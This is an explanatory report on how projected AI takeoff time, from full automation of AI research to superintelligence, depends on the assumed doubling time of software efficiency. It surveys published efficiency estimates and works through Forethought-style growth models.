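# Sensitivity of projected AI takeoff speed to the assumed doubling time of algorithmic efficiency

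## What do takeoff models mean by a doubling time of software efficiency?

AI takeoff is the transition from AI systems that roughly match human experts to superintelligence, meaning systems that far surpass those experts at almost every kind of thinking. Nobody knows whether it would take weeks, years or decades. Several research groups have built mathematical models to project its length, and most centre on one feedback loop: AI systems that can do AI research improve AI software, which makes them more productive researchers. Many modellers hold the supply of chips constant and model only improvements in software, because new chip designs take a long time to reach production, while a developer can apply a better training method almost at once.

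A takeoff model needs a starting speed, which is the pace at which AI software was improving before AI systems took over the research. Modellers usually express it as a doubling time, the number of months AI software takes to become twice as efficient. Published estimates differ several-fold, partly because people count different things.

### Software efficiency and effective compute

In this literature, software means every source of AI progress other than additional computation: algorithms, training data, fine-tuning, and the programs around a model that let it use tools. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, counts software as better when a developer needs less training computation to reach the same capability. Suppose training a model to a given capability takes 100 units of computation this year and, with better methods, 25 units next year. Software efficiency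 has then risen fourfold, which is two doublings in 12 months, so the doubling time is 6 months.

Developers seldom cut their computation by the full amount that better software allows. They can instead use all 100 units with the new methods and get a model that would have needed 400 units with the old ones. Those 400 units are the developer's effective compute, which is physical training computation multiplied by software efficiency. If the developer also triples its physical computation, it has 300 physical units and 1,200 effective ones. The Full Takeoff Model, which Open Philanthropy published in 2023, treats all algorithmic progress this way, so one arithmetic operation with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software.

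The multiplication is a simplification because it assumes that a new method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale of training, which Epoch AI doubts. Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, causes a different problem. Reproducing a known capability this way takes much less compute, but the developer can't use the same amount of compute to go beyond the larger model.

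Researchers often report a yearly factor instead of a doubling time. If efficiency grows m-fold a year, the doubling time τ (tau), in months, is

τ = 12 × ln 2 / ln m

so 3× a year gives 7.6 months, 5× gives 5.2 and 10× gives 3.6. The logarithm compresses differences: 10× a year sounds more than three times as fast as 3×, yet its doubling time is only about half as long. One Epoch AI researcher's best guess for the recent rate is around 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. In doubling times, that interval runs from 12 months down to 2.1.

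### Where takeoff starts and where it ends

Takeoff time, T, is the projected time from full automation of AI research to superintelligence. Full automation is the point at which AI systems can replace all the human researchers at an AI company. This definition doesn't specify how many AI systems replace each researcher or how good they are. A company might replace each researcher with one slightly better system or with a million far better ones. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), which models a period of rapid progress through software alone, assumes that each researcher is replaced by 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900.

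Other models use different milestones. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, starts from a superhuman coder. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced that forecast eight months later and redefined several of its terms. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, covers only the lead-up to takeoff, but its equations are similar to those of the other models.

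| Model | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, by economic value | AI could readily automate 100% of them |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | Superhuman coder | Superintelligence |
| Forethought | Full automation of AI research | No single milestone; the output is how many years of progress fit into one |
| AI Futures Project | Automated coder, or superhuman AI researcher | Superintelligence |
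| METR | January 2026 | 99% automation of AI research |

An automated coder can do all of a project's coding, while people still decide which experiments to run. A superhuman AI researcher also matches the best human researcher in research taste, the skill of choosing, designing and learning from experiments, so the project no longer needs human researchers. The AI Futures Project defines superintelligence as AI whose lead over the best human is twice the best human's lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

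These labels are easy to misread because their definitions vary. Under the April 2025 definition, a superhuman AI researcher had to work 30 times as fast as the best human and exist in 30 times as many copies. By December, it only had to match the best researchers' productivity. Forethought judges that its "full automation" is probably closer to the April superhuman coder than to the April superhuman researcher. The Full Takeoff Model's takeoff ends roughly where the others begin, and Open Philanthropy treats the further step to superintelligence separately, with a best guess of less than a year. The published medians therefore cover different intervals of AI progress and can't be compared directly without adjustment.

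A takeoff model needs a numerical endpoint for its equations, so it has to express "superintelligence" as an amount of further software progress, such as a number of doublings beyond full automation.

### The growth law

*Takeoff Forecast* rests on guesses about how long human researchers would need to get from each milestone to the next. The other models share an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for the production of ideas. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* applies it to software. The rate of software progress equals research effort raised to a power, times the software level raised to a power:

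dS/dt = a × E^λ × S^(1−β)

S is the level of software, E is research effort and a is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) is usually below 1, because researchers who work in parallel get in each other's way and duplicate work. A positive β (beta) means that improvements get harder to find as software advances. While humans do the research, E depends on hiring. After full automation the researchers are software, so E rises with S, and the added effort improves software further.

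What happens then depends mostly on the returns to research, r: the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) explains this with a toy model in which progress consists of writing papers. One AI system writes one paper a month, and two papers double efficiency, so the same chips can then run two systems. If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that 18, the growing workforce needs 2 months for the first doubling, then 3, then 4.5, and progress slows. If the number of papers needed grows only by half each time, from 2 to 3 to 4.5, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months and a little over 1. If that series continued without limit, efficiency would become infinite after 8 months.

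In the first case, cumulative effort must triple in the long run for each doubling of software efficiency, so r is ln 2 / ln 3, or 0.63. In the second, it must grow by 50%, so r is ln 2 / ln 1.5, or 1.71. The two cases fall on either side of r = 1, at which each doubling takes as long as the one before.

The toy model assumes that twice as many AI researchers get twice as much done. A parameter p, the returns to parallel work, relaxes that assumption. It is the number of times the pace of progress doubles when the amount of parallel research labour instantly doubles. Forethought uses a median of 0.3, so doubling the labour speeds progress up by only 23%. The figure is low because parallel researchers duplicate work and because research also needs computation for experiments, which extra researchers do not supply. With p included, each doubling takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the previous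 one. In the fast toy case, with p = 0.3 and r still at 1.71, each doubling takes 92% as long as the last instead of 75%, and the whole series takes about 24 months instead of 8. So p affects how sharply progress speeds up or slows down, but not which of the two happens.

The initial speed-up, f, is how many times faster software progress becomes when AI research is first fully automated. Forethought draws it from a range of 2 to 32 with a median of 8. If software efficiency doubled every 3 months beforehand, an f of 8 makes the first doubling after automation take about 11 days. The length of every later doubling is proportional to the first, so in this model doubling f halves the time each one takes, just as halving τ would.

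r cannot stay above 1 indefinitely, because no algorithm can achieve expert performance with arbitrarily little compute. The ceiling on software efficiency is known as effective limits. Forethought models it by subtracting a constant from r at each doubling, so that r reaches zero at the ceiling. This steady decline is an assumption; returns might stay high until close to the ceiling or fall sharply far below it.

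### Two senses in which an input matters

The simplest way to test an input is to change it alone. A modeller keeps every other input at its central value, changes τ from 7.6 months to 3.6, and sees how T changes. Puy, Lo Piano and colleagues (2022), in a paper on the sensitivity analysis software *sensobol*, object that this method explores little of the space of possible inputs and cannot detect interactions between them.

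The alternative starts from a Monte Carlo simulation, which runs the model many times with all the inputs drawn at random from their assumed ranges. The modeller then divides the variance of the outputs among the inputs. To find the share due to τ alone, the modeller fixes τ, averages the output over the other inputs, and repeats this across the range of τ. The first-order index is the variance of those averages divided by the total variance. It is the fraction by which the output variance would fall, on average, if we learned the true value of τ. The total-order index also includes the effects of τ in combination with other inputs.

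The two tests can give very different results. In a made-up model where takeoff time is τ multiplied by K, with K standing for everything else, doubling τ doubles the takeoff time whatever the value of K, which looks like a strong effect. Suppose τ ranges over a factor of 2 and K over a factor of 100, both evenly on a logarithmic scale. The variance of each logarithm is proportional to the square of its range, so the share due to τ is (ln 2)² / [(ln 2)² + (ln 100)²], or about 2%. If K instead ranges over a factor of 2, the share rises to half, although doubling τ has the same effect as before. A variance share therefore depends on the ranges the modeller chose as well as on the equations.

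The effect of a ceiling on software depends on r, so no single number describes it for every run. Raising the ceiling makes little difference if r starts below 1, because progress slows down long before reaching it, but in a run with high r the ceiling may determine how far the acceleration goes.

METR's sensitivity analysis combines the two methods. It steps through the range of one input while drawing the others at random, and plots the median date of 99% automation. The exponent β changes that date a lot, but the relative weight of labour in research hardly affects it because labour and computation both grow quickly in the model.

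The variance shares add up to the total only if the inputs are independent, and τ and r may well not be, because researchers estimate r partly from the speed of software progress. Variance is also a poor summary of very lopsided outputs, as Puy and colleagues acknowledge, and takeoff times are very lopsided. In the AI Futures Project's simulations, some runs go from superhuman researcher to superintelligence in months, while others stall until more computation is available. Using the logarithm of T helps with the long tail, but a run that never finishes has no finite T, so a modeller has to count such runs separately.

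### Two meanings of "software doubled"

In the example with 100 and 25 units, software doubles when a developer can train the same model with half the computation, which is a gain in training efficiency. But the feedback loop depends on research labour, which more efficient training does not directly add, so Forethought measures software in terms of AI workers. In this broader sense, software doubles when a developer can run twice as many parallel copies of its AI on the same computation, or when a gain in capability or speed helps AI research as much as doubling the copies would.

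The second kind of doubling is faster. Forethought starts from an estimate that training efficiency doubles every 8 or 9 months, and shortens it to 6 to allow for improvements that developers make after the main training run. It then supposes that a developer uses a doubling of training efficiency to train a more capable model, and estimates how many doublings of the workforce that model would be worth. Small machine-learning experiments suggest about 1.7, and studies of human productivity about 2.5. The paper uses 2, which turns 6 months into 3. The same progress is therefore 4× a year when measured in training efficiency and 16× when measured in workforce.

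The same step doubles the estimate of r, from 1.4 to 2.8, before other corrections bring it down to 1.2. The endpoint must also be converted, so ten doublings of training efficiency become twenty doublings in parallel copies. Either way, the work takes 60 months at the old pace (10 × 6 or 20 × 3). Mixing the two measures would wrongly give 30 months (10 × 3) or 120 months (20 × 6).

Published numbers that agree can be just as misleading. A rate of 10× a year means a doubling time of 3.6 months, close to Forethought's 3 months. But the 10× refers to training efficiency, so the same conversion would shorten the doubling time to 1.8 months.

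The conversion rate of 2 is a judgement based on thin evidence, and the AI Futures Project considers parallel workers a much less natural unit than the quality of research taste. Measuring only the computation needed to run a given AI, and leaving out capability gains, avoids the conversion. Forethought also tries this and gets an r between 1 and 2 before any correction for fixed computation, compared with about 4 for the broader measure at the same stage.

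## How fast has software efficiency been improving?

Researchers have been estimating how fast software efficiency improves since 2020, and most of their central estimates are between 2× and 20× a year. The uncertainty within a single estimate is often as wide as the spread between estimates. Nearly all of these studies measure training efficiency, so the doubling times below are for training efficiency, not for the number of AI workers a developer can run.

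### Image recognition and early language models

Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown made one of the first estimates in 2020. They re-implemented popular successors to AlexNet, the best image-recognition network of 2012, and measured how little computation was needed to match its accuracy. By 2019 the computation needed had fallen 44-fold, which they expressed as a doubling of efficiency every 16 months. The result is easy to interpret because the accuracy target was fixed, but it covers only one task, at a level of accuracy that soon became ordinary.

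Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2022) fitted a statistical model to image-recognition systems from the preceding decade. They estimated that software efficiency doubled every 9 months, with a 95% interval of 3.6 to 25 months. That interval is equivalent to efficiency growing by between 1.4× and 10× per year.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, applied the same approach to text. They collected over 400 language models from 2012 to 2023 and kept the 231 for which they knew the size, the amount of training data and the publication date. Their measure of performance was loss, which is high when a model predicts the next piece of text badly and falls as it improves. They began with a scaling law, an equation that relates loss to the resources used in training:

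L = A/N^u + B/D^v

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), D is the amount of training text, and A, B, u and v are constants. They then let each parameter and each piece of text count for more as the years pass, as if better methods had given the developer a larger model and more data. The fit shows how fast these "effective" quantities grew. Training computation is roughly proportional to N × D, so gains in the two multiply, and their doubling times combine as

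1/τ = 1/τ_N + 1/τ_D

If better methods doubled effective parameters every 24 months and effective data every 12, for example, software efficiency would double every 8.

With the real data, Ho and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3. That is 2.7× a year, which later writers usually round to 3×. They compared around 90 versions of the equation by testing how well each predicted the performance of models left out of the fit, so the result doesn't depend on one arbitrary choice of formula. Progress is probably less smooth than the equation suggests, though. They calculated that one 2022 paper, which showed developers how to split computation better between model size and training data, cut the computation needed for large models by a factor of 2 to 4.

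Many takeoff modellers have relied on this 3× figure, but its data stop in 2023 and cover only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Since then, developers have put much of their effort into post-training, which includes fine-tuning and the reinforcement learning that teaches models to reason through problems. Epoch AI also lists a version recalculated on updated data, which keeps the central estimate at 3× a year but widens the interval to between 1.5× and 64×, equivalent to doubling times from 20 months down to 2.

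### Estimates from newer models

Newer studies mostly measure capability with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Models tend to master a benchmark within a few years or even months, so a single benchmark can't track progress for long. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) addresses this by placing many models and benchmarks on one numerical scale. It then compares each model's position with the computation used to train it. The computation needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year, which means that efficiency doubled every 4.6 months.

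The 95% intervals for that estimate run from 2× to 50× across model families. The estimate also depends on the method. A simpler regression gave 20× a year (7× to 40×), while direct observation of how much computation successive models needed gave a central figure of 10×, with individual results between 2× and 400×.

Two other studies from 2025 gave lower estimates. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, use their own statistical model to estimate 3× a year, with a 95% interval from 2× to 40×. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also gives about 3×, but for the cost of running models, after adjusting for cheaper hardware and competition between sellers. A developer can make a model cheaper to run without making it cheaper to train, so the two estimates support each other less than they appear to.

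The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Scher fitted a line to the models that had reached some level of capability with less training computation than any earlier model. Between 2023 and 2025, the computation needed to reach a given level fell by roughly 16× to 60× a year, including gains from post-training. Scher's overall guess, according to Epoch AI, is 20× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

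A reader of the post's LessWrong version objected that two models, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, account for most of this result. Both developers are widely thought to have used enormous amounts of computation to make up for inefficient methods, which would inflate the measured gains. Suppose a developer uses four times as much computation as the best methods require, and a year later a competitor matches the model with a twelfth of the computation. The data would then show a twelvefold gain, although the best methods improved only threefold. The reader expected that, without those two models, Scher's method would give results similar to earlier work.

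Comparing two models can give a wildly wrong estimate of how fast efficiency is improving. In an extreme case, OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training computation. A fivefold gain every month would compound to a gain of 5^12, or about 240 million times, in a year.

I think the objection is a strong one for the purposes of takeoff.

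The relevant rate for a takeoff model is how fast a leading developer improves its own methods. A follower can copy published techniques and train on a stronger model's outputs, neither of which helps the leader. Scher's figures therefore belong near the top of the plausible range.

Controlled experiments suggest slower progress. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of published training recipes and public text collections, with one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the computation needed for a given benchmark score by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives about 44× in six years. That is 1.9× a year, or a doubling time of 13 months.

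This is probably too low for a leading company. Patel and Han could use only public methods, they tested only pre-training, and their largest runs used 10^19 arithmetic operations, millions of times fewer than frontier models need. They also argue that better model designs helped mainly by making very large training runs possible, a benefit that can't be measured at small scale. On the other hand, they suspect that careful data selection helps small models more than large ones, which would make the gain from data smaller at the frontier.

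In 2026, after reviewing most of these studies, Epoch AI researcher Ho arrived at the best guess of 10× a year mentioned earlier. It is higher than the benchmark paper's 6× partly because it is meant to cover all training, including post-training. Ho admits that the numbers might change from one day to the next. One reason to believe in a rate of several times a year is that quite different methods are all consistent with it. Another is that gpt-oss-20b, a small model OpenAI released in 2025, does far better than GPT-3 from 2020 on MMLU, a broad exam, with the same amount of training computation. Epoch AI puts the rate implied by this comparison at 2× to 5× a year.

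In the table, the conversions between yearly factors and doubling times are this report's own arithmetic.

| Estimate | Yearly factor | Doubling time (months) | Period | Data | Published interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 1.7× | 16 | 2012–2019 | Image recognition | – |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | 2.5× | 9 | Decade to 2022 | Image recognition | 3.6 to 25 months (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues | 2.7× | 8.4 | 2012–2023 | Language models' loss | 4.5 to 14.3 months (95%) |
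| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6× | 4.6 | To 2025 | Scores on many benchmarks | 2× to 50× (95%) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3× | 7.6 | To 2025 | Language models, mostly pre-training | 2× to 40× (95%) |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3× | 7.6 | To 2025 | Cost of running models | – |
| MIRI | 16× to 60× | 3.0 to 2.0 | 2023–2025 | Models catching up with the frontier | 2× to 200× (80%) |
| Patel and Han | 1.9× | 13 | 2019–2025 | Small training experiments | – |
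| Ho's best guess, for Epoch AI | 10× | 3.6 | Recent years | Judgement from published estimates | 2× to 50× (80%) |

### Why the estimates differ

Apart from the experiments, these studies estimate the rate of improvement from models that companies have released. For each model, they need a release date, a capability score and the amount of training computation. Companies often keep the amount of computation secret, so researchers have to estimate it. Few models have all three, and a trend line fitted to a handful of points can have almost any slope. At one capability level, for example, Scher's method gave a rate of 30,000× a year.

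The estimates are probably too low because they miss gains from post-training. Some newer studies capture part of these gains, but companies publish too little about post-training computation for anyone to work out a trend. Epoch AI cites a roughly tenfold efficiency gain from early reasoning models on difficult science and mathematics questions, but that is a single jump, not a yearly rate. Anthropic has informally suggested 3× a year for post-training, without giving its reasoning. Multiplying that by 3× for pre-training would give 9× a year, which is close to Ho's guess, but both factors are too uncertain for the match to be strong evidence.

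Other problems could make the estimates too high. Developers may tune their models to do well on benchmarks, so scores rise faster than real ability, although Ho expects the effect to be modest. Some efficiency gains also grow with the size of the training run, so part of what looks like better software may come from bigger runs.

Parker Whitfill has raised a more serious objection to one of Ho's papers. Its statistical model assumes that every company has equally good software at any given time. Suppose one company with excellent methods matches a competitor that has poor methods and ten times the computation. If their software is assumed to be equal, extra computation appears to add very little capability, so nearly all the improvement over the years appears to come from software. If the companies with the most computation also have the best methods, the model underestimates software's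 contribution instead.

Whitfill argued that correcting for this could make growth up to nine times slower. The full correction would reduce a rate of 6× a year to 1.2×, which is a doubling time of about 42 months. That is the extreme case. Ho still considers growth of several times a year more likely, but he calls the objection potentially devastating.

### What Anthropic disclosed about training computation

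In December 2026 Anthropic released some of the information that outside researchers had lacked. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, gives the company's record of pre-training loss. *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. That count includes post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Because the figure covers most of the models but not all, the largest may have used more.

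Kaplan attributes this to algorithmic progress, which he says has driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. Ho and colleagues, by contrast, found that additional computation contributed more than better algorithms from 2012 to 2023. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10^26 operations. He still describes computation as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments and synthetic data use so much of it.

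None of this gives a yearly rate. If Anthropic's training runs hardly grew, software could account for most of the progress whether efficiency improved 2× or 20× a year. But the disclosure does affect the published estimates. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that outsiders generally overestimate how much computation Claude models need. Overestimating every model by the same proportion would not change the estimated rate, because the rate depends on the change between models. But if researchers had the right figure for a 2024 model and credited a 2026 model with four times its true computation, they would underestimate the two-year efficiency gain by a factor of four, and a true rate of 6× a year would look like 3×.

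McCandlish also said that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic can't confirm this because it can't see its competitors' data. If it is right, this supports Whitfill's point that software quality differs between companies.

### What OpenAI's loss curve can show

Two weeks earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist had published the pre-training loss of 13 of the company's models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same body of text from its codebase (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

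The loss curve alone doesn't show whether software efficiency is now improving seven times as fast, because loss falls when a developer uses either better methods or more computation. Converting loss into efficiency also requires knowing how much a given increase in effective compute lowers the loss. To illustrate with invented rates, if each tenfold increase lowers loss by 0.15, a fall of 0.156 represents an 11-fold rise in effective compute. If each tenfold increase lowers loss by only 0.05, the same fall represents a rise of about 1,300-fold. In both cases, an unknown part of the rise would come from more physical computation.

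The timing is also hard to interpret. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) points out that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pre-training for two years, and that its president described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the sudden drop combines a backlog of ordinary research with a delayed increase in computation. Averaging the fall in loss from February 2024 to November 2026 gives about 0.06 a year, less than three times the earlier pace, and some of that fall would still come from the extra computation.

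Anthropic's curve also steepened, but by less. Based on figures reported by 机器之心, it fell by about 0.018 a year from March 2023 to February 2025 and by about 0.043 a year, a little over twice as fast, between April and November 2026. The last point is an unreleased model, which makes the recent pace look faster than it is. The two companies test on different data, so only the changes within each curve are comparable.

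Measurement problems could account for part of the acceleration in OpenAI's data. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that OpenAI changed how its models divide text into pieces, which can affect the scores, and that the company admits its test set is small. He doubts that the acceleration is an artefact but doesn't rule it out.

Pre-training loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, which has produced some of the largest recent gains. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, yet they score 127 and 149 on Anthropic's combined index of capabilities. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3, at 0.876, but scores only 137. METR also found no acceleration in capabilities to match the recent, faster fall in OpenAI's loss. The loss curve is decent evidence that OpenAI's pre-training improved faster in 2026, but it can't give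 a value for τ.

### The range used from here on

The calculations that follow use Ho's interval of 2× to 50× a year. This corresponds to doubling times of 2.1 to 12 months, so the longest is 5.6 times the shortest. Small experiments with public methods give results close to the slow end, and Scher's highest estimate for models catching up with the frontier is close to the fast end. Most central estimates for language models fall between the two.

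Ho's best guess, 3.6 months, is closer to the fast end of this range. It is 1.7 times the doubling time at the fast end, while the doubling time at the slow end is 3.3 times the best guess. Because this is an 80% interval, Ho gives a one-in-five chance that the true rate lies outside it. Measuring software in AI workers, using Forethought's conversion, would halve the doubling times at the two ends to 6 months and about 1.1 months, leaving the 5.6-fold spread unchanged.

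## How much does takeoff time change if only the doubling time changes?

In Forethought's model, the effect of Ho's 5.6-fold range for the doubling time τ can be calculated by hand, and it depends on how the distance from full automation to superintelligence is defined. If that distance is a fixed number of software doublings, takeoff time is exactly proportional to τ, so it also varies 5.6-fold. If it is a fixed number of years of progress at the past rate, takeoff time depends much less on τ, and at r = 1 it doesn't depend on τ at all.

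### The update rule

The model is a loop that moves software forward one doubling at a time. The first doubling after full automation takes τ / f months, which is the old doubling time divided by the initial speed-up. Each pass through the loop then has four steps:

1. Double the level of software.
2. Add the current doubling time to the clock.
3. Multiply the doubling time by 2^(p(1/r − 1)) to get the length of the next doubling.
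4. Subtract a constant from r, chosen so that r reaches zero when software reaches its effective limits.

Step 3 follows from the growth law for ideas. Forethought models research effort as L^α × C^(1−α), where L is labour and C is computation for experiments, and sets α to 0.5. C stays fixed, and after full automation L is proportional to the level of software, written A here because S has another use below. The growth law then makes the growth rate of software proportional to A^(αλ − β). The doubling time is ln 2 divided by the growth rate, so each time A doubles, the doubling time changes by a factor of 2^(β − αλ).

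Forethought then defines p as αλ and r as αλ/β, because the available evidence bears more directly on r than on β. With its central values of α = 0.5, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25, p is 0.3, r is 1.2 and the exponent is −0.05. Each doubling therefore takes 96.6% as long as the one before.

Now call the multiplier from step 3 k₁ on the first pass, k₂ on the second, and so on. The successive doublings take τ/f, then (τ/f) × k₁, then (τ/f) × k₁ × k₂. Adding them up gives

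T = (τ / f) × (1 + k₁ + k₁k₂ + …) = (τ / f) × S

S is the total length of all the doublings, in units of the first. It depends on r, p, the number of doublings and the distance to effective limits, but not on τ or f. The proportionality is exact even when software approaches a ceiling, because step 4 lowers r once per doubling, however long that doubling took. Forethought notes that doubling f makes the whole process twice as fast and doubles its peak speed. Halving τ has the same effect.

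When r stays constant, every multiplier has the same value k, and N doublings give

S = (1 − k^N) / (1 − k)

At r = 1, S is just N.

### A worked example

This example uses Forethought's central values (r = 1.2, p = 0.3, f = 8), ignores effective limits, and assumes that superintelligence lies 20 doublings beyond full automation. Then k is 0.966 and S is 14.7. If τ is 12 months, the first doubling takes 1.5 months and all 20 take 22 months.

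Forethought measures software in AI workers, so a doubling time for training efficiency has to be halved before it goes into the formula. The table gives takeoff times for both kinds of estimate, calculated by applying Forethought's formula to the unrounded doubling times discussed earlier. Forethought doesn't publish these takeoff times itself.

| Yearly growth | τ (months) | T if τ counts AI workers (months) | T if τ counts training efficiency (months) |
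|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 12 | 22 | 11 |
| 3× | 7.6 | 13.9 | 6.9 |
| 6× | 4.6 | 8.5 | 4.3 |
| 10× | 3.6 | 6.6 | 3.3 |
| 16× | 3.0 | 5.5 | 2.8 |
| 50× | 2.1 | 3.9 | 2.0 |

Takeoff time falls from nearly two years to under four months down one column, and from 11 months to 2 months down the other. Adding a ceiling a fixed number of doublings away would lengthen every time in a column by the same proportion.

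Most of the absolute difference is at the slow end. Going from 2× to 3× a year cuts the time in the third column by 8 months, while going from 16× to 50× cuts it by less than 2 months. Because of the logarithm in the formula for τ, raising the assumed rate from 10× to 20× a year shortens the projected takeoff by only 23%.

### The same rule in other models

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) does a very similar calculation, starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months and assuming that each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. Nine doublings then take about 17 months, by which point software is improving more than ten times as fast as at the start. The nine doublings would take about 46 months if the first took 12 months, and about 8 months if the first took 2.1 months.

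Chan and colleagues differ from Forethought in ways that partly offset each other. They leave out compute bottlenecks, and their estimates of the exponents (λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01) make progress accelerate much more sharply. But they include no initial speed-up, so the first doubling after full automation takes as long as one does today. An initial speed-up of f = 8 would cut their 17 months to about 2.

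Both calculations treat the pace as constant within each doubling. In reality it would rise continuously, so even the first doubling would take less than its nominal length. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, work out how much this matters, using the exponents from Chan and colleagues. Their continuous version of the equation has software reach infinity at

T* = 1 / (ε × g)

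Here g is the initial growth rate, equal to ln 2 / 4.5 per month, and ε is λ − β, or 0.39. This gives a T* of 16.65 months, which is again proportional to the doubling time. But the first doubling takes 3.94 months, not 4.5. If a modeller instead requires it to take exactly 4.5 months, T* becomes 19.00 months. Setting the monthly growth rate to 1/4.5, without the ln 2, gives 11.54 months. The same "4.5 months" can therefore give answers that differ by a factor of 1.6, depending only on how the modeller interprets it. Forethought's central case is much less sensitive to this because its acceleration is gentler. Letting the pace rise within each doubling would shorten the takeoff times in the table by less than 2%.

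Li and colleagues also let improvements arrive at random moments, with shorter average waits as software gets better. The whole distribution of times to takeoff is still proportional to τ. If each improvement doubles the level of software, their formulas imply an average of 19 months until software reaches infinity, with a standard deviation of 7 months. Doubling τ raises these to 38 and 14 months. Li and colleagues present such dates as illustrations of the mathematics, not as forecasts.

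### When takeoff time stops being proportional

T is proportional to τ only if every length of time in the model scales with τ, and the length of training runs may not. Chan and colleagues note that frontier runs can take 3 months or more, and AI researchers can't necessarily shorten them by having ideas faster.

If takeoff included one 3-month training run that nothing could speed up, the longest and shortest times in the third column of the table would become 25 and 6.9 months, and the range would shrink from 5.6-fold to 3.6-fold. A fixed delay at every step would matter more. In Li and colleagues' delayed-feedback models, any such delay, however short, prevents software from reaching infinity in finite time.

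Forethought includes retraining in one variant of its model, but assumes that training runs get shorter as progress gets faster. Each time the pace of progress doubles, training time has to halve, and developers use some of their software gains to shorten it. In the worked example, S rises only from 14.7 to 14.9, and T stays proportional to τ.

In a second variant, takeoff time is no longer proportional to τ, because the speed-up from AI builds gradually over five calendar years instead of arriving all at once. Halving τ doesn't shorten those five years, so it can't halve the total time.

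### What Forethought's 3 months counts

Forethought never varies τ. Its Monte Carlo simulation draws f, r, p and the distance to effective limits at random, but every run uses a recent doubling time of 3 months, measured in AI workers. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) uses the same broad unit.

Ho's best guess in that unit is 1.8 months, so assuming 3 months is less aggressive than a comparison with the published estimates suggests. Using Ho's figure in Forethought's model would shorten takeoff in the worked example from 5.5 months to 3.3 months.

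Forethought defines f relative to the pace of software progress in 2020–2024. If AI tools had already sped up research by the time of a later estimate, combining that estimate with the same f would count part of the speed-up twice.

The 4.5 months in Chan and colleagues' calculation is also a doubling time for training efficiency. They don't halve it, because they assume that one doubling of training efficiency is worth one doubling of the effective number of researchers, an assumption they call potentially questionable. Their estimate of past progress is therefore faster than Forethought's (training efficiency doubles every 4.5 months rather than every 6), but they use a longer doubling time in the formula (4.5 months rather than 3). Halving it would reduce their 17 months to about 9 if nothing else changed, but r would change too, since its value depends on the same unit.

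### Doublings or years of past progress

All the calculations so far have fixed the number of doublings in advance. Suppose a modeller thinks instead that superintelligence is Y years of software progress away, at the pace before automation. Those years contain 12Y/τ doublings, so a slower past pace makes each doubling longer but also means that there are fewer of them to get through. At r = 1, the two effects cancel exactly:

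T = (τ / f) × (12Y / τ) = 12Y / f

With f = 8, three years of past software progress take 4.5 months whatever τ is. If τ is 12 months, AI researchers need 3 doublings of 1.5 months each. If τ is 2 months, they need 18 doublings of about a week each, which take the same 4.5 months.

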